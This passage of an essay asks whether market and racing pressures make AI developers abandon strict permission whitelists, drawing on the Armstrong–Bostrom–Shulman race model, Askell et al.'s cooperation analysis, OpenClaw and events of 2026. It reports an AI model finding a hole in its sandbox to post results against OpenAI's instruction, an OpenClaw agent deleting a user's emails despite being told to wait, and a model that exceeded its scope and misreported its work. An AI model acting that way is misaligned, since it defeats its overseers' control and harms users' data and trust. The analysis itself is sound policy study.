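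One of the incidents at OpenAI also bears on how much restrictions reduce a model's usefulness. The model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted them there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later records cite it. The model had found the schedule before it broke out, so the sandbox hadn't prevented the discovery, though it would have kept the schedule from the other competitors.

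## Whether competition punishes strict whitelists

In that contest, outsiders would have borne the downside of a secure sandbox, but in a market, the developer that restricts its AI usually bears it. That developer goes without whatever the restriction excludes, while its rivals remain free to sell it.

Suppose two companies sell agents to accountants. One company limits its agent to a strict whitelist, and the agent finishes 80 of every 100 jobs. The other company's agent has no whitelist and finishes 95. Most customers buy the unrestricted agent, so the careful company eventually drops its whitelist (competitive defection), even if its managers still think the whitelist was right.

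A restriction can drive customers away even if it never blocks a useful plan, because of the overhead that Turner mentioned in 2019. Agents working under Sapien's rules took about 24% longer on Toolathlon's tasks, and that delay alone might lead a customer in a hurry to switch to a faster product.

### Users, companies and developers

Users turn off an agent's permission requests because they want to finish their work, even when no rival product tempts them, and much of the damage they risk is to their own files. A company that picks a less restricted agent for its staff also risks its customers' data, but it can employ people to weigh the risk and may have to pay if something goes wrong. A developer or state racing to build the most powerful AI might gain far more by cutting safeguards, and could harm people everywhere, most of whom had no say. Users' willingness to turn off permission requests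 is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do in such a race.

These groups do influence each other. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the filing on how people who like Claude promote it at work, which spreads its use to their teams and then to whole organisations. If individual users prefer agents that interrupt them less, a developer that wants business customers has a reason to please those users first.

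### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the most dangerous kind of defection. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − s, where s is that team's level of safety.

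Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.6, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, A wins with −0.1 to B's −0.3, and the risk of disaster is 10%. But if only B cuts its safety level to 0.5, its score rises to 0.1, so the less capable team wins and the risk rises to 50%.

A would not keep its safety at 0.9 if it saw this coming. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They assumed that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. With e at 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. With e at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

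leader's safety = its lead over the second team / e, up to a maximum of 1

A's lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 1, A cuts its safety to 0.2, because B could then catch up only by taking no precautions. A wins, as the most capable team always does in equilibrium, but the risk is 80%, higher than when B won by cheating on safety. With an enmity of 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

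These figures are for one pair of teams. To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, a number that measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks when μ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
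| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk here. To the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skip precautions. Teams without this information don't have these reasons.

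Adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The model can't show that whitelists make teams lose races, because it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it covers only one race, in which a losing team gets nothing except whatever value it places on a rival succeeding safely. It does show how much safety teams might give up if precautions really do slow them down, and that the more capable team can win and still be reckless.

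### When keeping a whitelist is rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated careless racing as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being careless. Industries have sometimes solved such problems.

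They compared what a company can expect if it cooperates (here, by keeping its whitelist) and if it defects (by dropping it). Let p be the chance, in the company's opinion, that its rival keeps its own whitelist. Keeping the whitelist is rational when:

p × (payoff if both keep) + (1 − p) × (payoff if only this company keeps) > p × (payoff if only this company drops) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both drop)

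Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both keep their whitelists and 4 if both drop them. If only one drops its whitelist, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Each company then gets 2 more by dropping its whitelist, whatever its rival does, so both drop theirs and get 4 each instead of 10.

Small changes to the payoffs can alter this. If courts make a company pay for its accidents when it alone drops its whitelist, its payoff might fall from 12 to 9. Keeping the whitelist is then rational if the rival is more than 67% likely to keep its own. If engineers also improve the whitelist so that the only company using one gets 3 instead of 2, that threshold falls to 50%. And if regulators would close most of the market after both companies dropped their whitelists, the payoff for both dropping might fall from 4 to 1, which would make keeping the whitelist better whatever the rival does.

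Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is always worth so much. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and some research suggests they often do better. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that defects today can expect retaliation later. And a safety agreement needn't stop them from competing just as hard on everything else.

Askell and colleagues' best example is the pharmaceutical industry. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to sell the least tested drug. The researchers think this is mostly because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard for selling a drug. Drug licensing is a strict whitelist, since a company may sell only the medicines that a regulator has approved. This whitelist has lasted despite fierce competition because it applies to every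 company and chemists remain free to look for molecules that aren't on it.

AI developers have weaker incentives to make their products safe. Askell and colleagues pointed out that customers can't easily judge how safe an AI is, that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and that developers can move to a country with looser rules. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back the nuclear body with sanctions.

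Agreements also fail if nobody can tell who is breaking them. A whitelist is easier to check than vaguer safeguards because an inspector can read it. But the inspector would have to read it closely, since one entry as broad as "any Python program" would make the rest of the list almost meaningless.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in late 2025, comes closest to a market test of broad permissions. People run it on their own computers and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can change files, run commands, manage email and browse the web. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that the security firm Bitsight found 679 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February.

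OpenClaw quickly drew security warnings. Geo.tv's *Is OpenClaw, AI agent formerly known as Clawdbot, safe to use?* (2026) reported that Steinberger himself admitted no setup was perfectly secure. Cisco warned businesses about an agent that could both read sensitive data and send messages out, and China's industry ministry urged organisations to audit their use of OpenClaw, according to SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here*. Steinberger said that OpenClaw was a hobbyist project and not for people without technical knowledge.

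Even people with that knowledge had trouble. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting. It deleted hundreds of her emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. A whitelist that excluded deletion would have prevented this, because it would not have depended on the agent following her instruction.

The warnings affected organisations more visibly than individuals. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies told staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, though thousands of people attended a training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, told the magazine that he would "by no means" give the agent unfettered access to his business.

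OpenClaw's developers added controls but did not require them. Version 2.0, released in August, was easier to install and included a sandbox for untrusted code that was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register. By October, the documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) had a "Why OpenClaw" section with pages on the trust boundary, written policies and users' roles. In November, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) described how OpenClaw had grown rapidly over the year and was trying to win large companies as customers.

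TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* quotes Steinberger, who has worked with OpenAI since February, arguing for a second agent that grants or refuses permissions to the one doing the work. He said this greatly increased his trust in letting the working agent run freely, so for him, at least, a check on permissions made an agent more useful.

The early rush supports the objection, because many people chose an agent with very broad access while experts were publicly urging caution. But OpenClaw also worked with the chat apps people already used and let them choose the model behind it. Nobody offered an otherwise identical agent with a whitelist, so we can't tell how much of its appeal came from its permissions. Bitsight's figures are also a poor count of users, since they leave out copies hidden from the internet and may include copies people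 installed and forgot. The later history fits the objection less well, because a project famous for broad permissions began to advertise its controls to attract companies.

### Pauses, pledges and a shelved model

Developers made several public decisions in 2026 about giving up speed for safety. These decisions concerned safeguards in general, and none was between a strict whitelist and a looser one.

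The clearest case of defection came in February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the equilibrium in the race model, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

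OpenAI did the opposite in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

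Holding back a flagship model is costly when a close rival is competing for the same customers, but this delay was short. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the replacement mainly for its professional work, coding and lower cost. Cutting off internet access comes closest to whitelisting because it limits what a model can reach. But OpenAI did this during training, where customers wouldn't directly notice what the models could no longer do.

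Companies have matched each other's easier commitments more readily than the harder ones. When Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share filing, the commentator thezvi writes that Anthropic also wants to slow AI development, but only if the whole industry does. By late November, OpenAI had published figures on how its models' pretraining had improved over time and had asked other developers to do the same. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI also proposed using such figures to help pace development.

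Askell and colleagues' reasoning suggests that if strict whitelists reduce usefulness as much as critics say, developers will wait for others to adopt them first. A company loses little by being the only one to publish data, but it could lose its market by being the only one to slow down, and developers would treat such whitelists like slowing down.

Developers may resist whitelists most strongly inside their own laboratories. Thezvi reads the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. A strict whitelist on that work might set a developer back years, and customers would never see the list or know to ask for it.

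### When a whitelist helps a seller

An unrestricted AI can also hurt its developer. In its filing, Anthropic warns that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports two more warnings, that a failure to manage safety could damage the brand and that other developers may not adopt similar precautions. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which would hurt Anthropic even if its own models had not caused the incident. This risk matches the last change in the payoff example. Companies selling shares usually disclose even unlikely risks, so the filing shows only that Anthropic takes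 these possibilities seriously enough to list them.

Whether such risks make a whitelist profitable depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose an unrestricted agent is worth $1,000 a month to a customer and a whitelisted one is worth $900. Each month, the unrestricted agent has a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 accident, and the whitelisted agent has a 0.1% chance. After expected accident costs, the unrestricted agent is worth $800 and the whitelisted one $880, so a well-informed customer who pays for accidents prefers the whitelist.

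If two-thirds of the damage falls on outsiders who can't claim compensation, the customer subtracts only about $67 for the unrestricted agent and $7 for the whitelisted one, which leaves $933 and $893. The customer therefore buys the unrestricted agent, even though it is still the worse choice for everyone taken together. Liability law could reverse this by making either the customer or the developer pay for the outsiders' losses.

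A whitelist can also help a seller compete if it makes an agent more reliable. GPT-5 did better as an in-car assistant with fixed checks than without them, so a seller of that assistant would have lost customers by removing the checks. Whitelists are most likely to help in jobs with clear rules, where most of the forbidden actions are mistakes. In a search for new drugs or proofs, more of the forbidden actions would be good ideas.

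Customers also have to believe the seller's safety claims. Few can test whether an agent's chance of causing an accident is 1% or 0.1%, and a rival can easily claim to be just as safe. A short list of what the agent may touch is easier to check than a general promise of safety, which may be why security-minded companies ask for such a list. The list helps the seller less with individual users, who tend to notice interruptions more than accidents that didn't happen.

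### Whether narrow lists and expansion reduce the temptation

Both replies to the objection are attempts to reduce the usefulness lost to whitelists, and the race model can show how much that might help. Suppose complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole point, so the score becomes c − s/2. Doubling every team's score to 2c − s doesn't change who wins, so this is the same race as before with capabilities twice as large, which raises μ from 1 to 2.

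Safeguards that put a team at less of a disadvantage reduce the risk considerably, but they help less when more teams compete. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero if nobody knows any capabilities, from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% if every team knows them all. With five teams, it falls from 80% to 60% if nobody knows any capabilities, and from 83% to 67% if teams know their own or everyone's.

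A narrow whitelist should reduce an AI's usefulness less than a broad one because it leaves the AI free on most tasks. A company selling office agents could restrict only payments and deletions, and few customers would leave. But the calculation assumes that safety stays the same when the loss of usefulness is halved, and a narrow list protects people only if it covers the dangerous work. Rivals also have the most to gain from some of that work. For example, developers are racing to build an AI that designs its own successors, which would be an obvious candidate for a strict whitelist. Narrow whitelists may therefore remove the temptation to defect in ordinary software but barely reduce it in the race that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

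Expanding a whitelist over time makes a company less tempted to abandon it, since the company can expect to add useful options later. But companies can then compete by demanding less evidence before adding an option. Suppose two companies can each run 100 trials a day of a new kind of action. One waits for 3,000 trials without a failure and the other for 300. Both can truthfully advertise a whitelist that grows only on evidence, but the second company starts selling after three days instead of 30, and its upper bound on the failure rate is ten times as high.

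The careful company won't necessarily lose, because it can use the 27 days between the two launches to learn from reported problems among its rival's customers and avoid the same mistakes. But if the action can cause an irreversible disaster, waiting doesn't protect anyone from the rival's agent, and only a rule requiring both companies to run the same number of trials would help.
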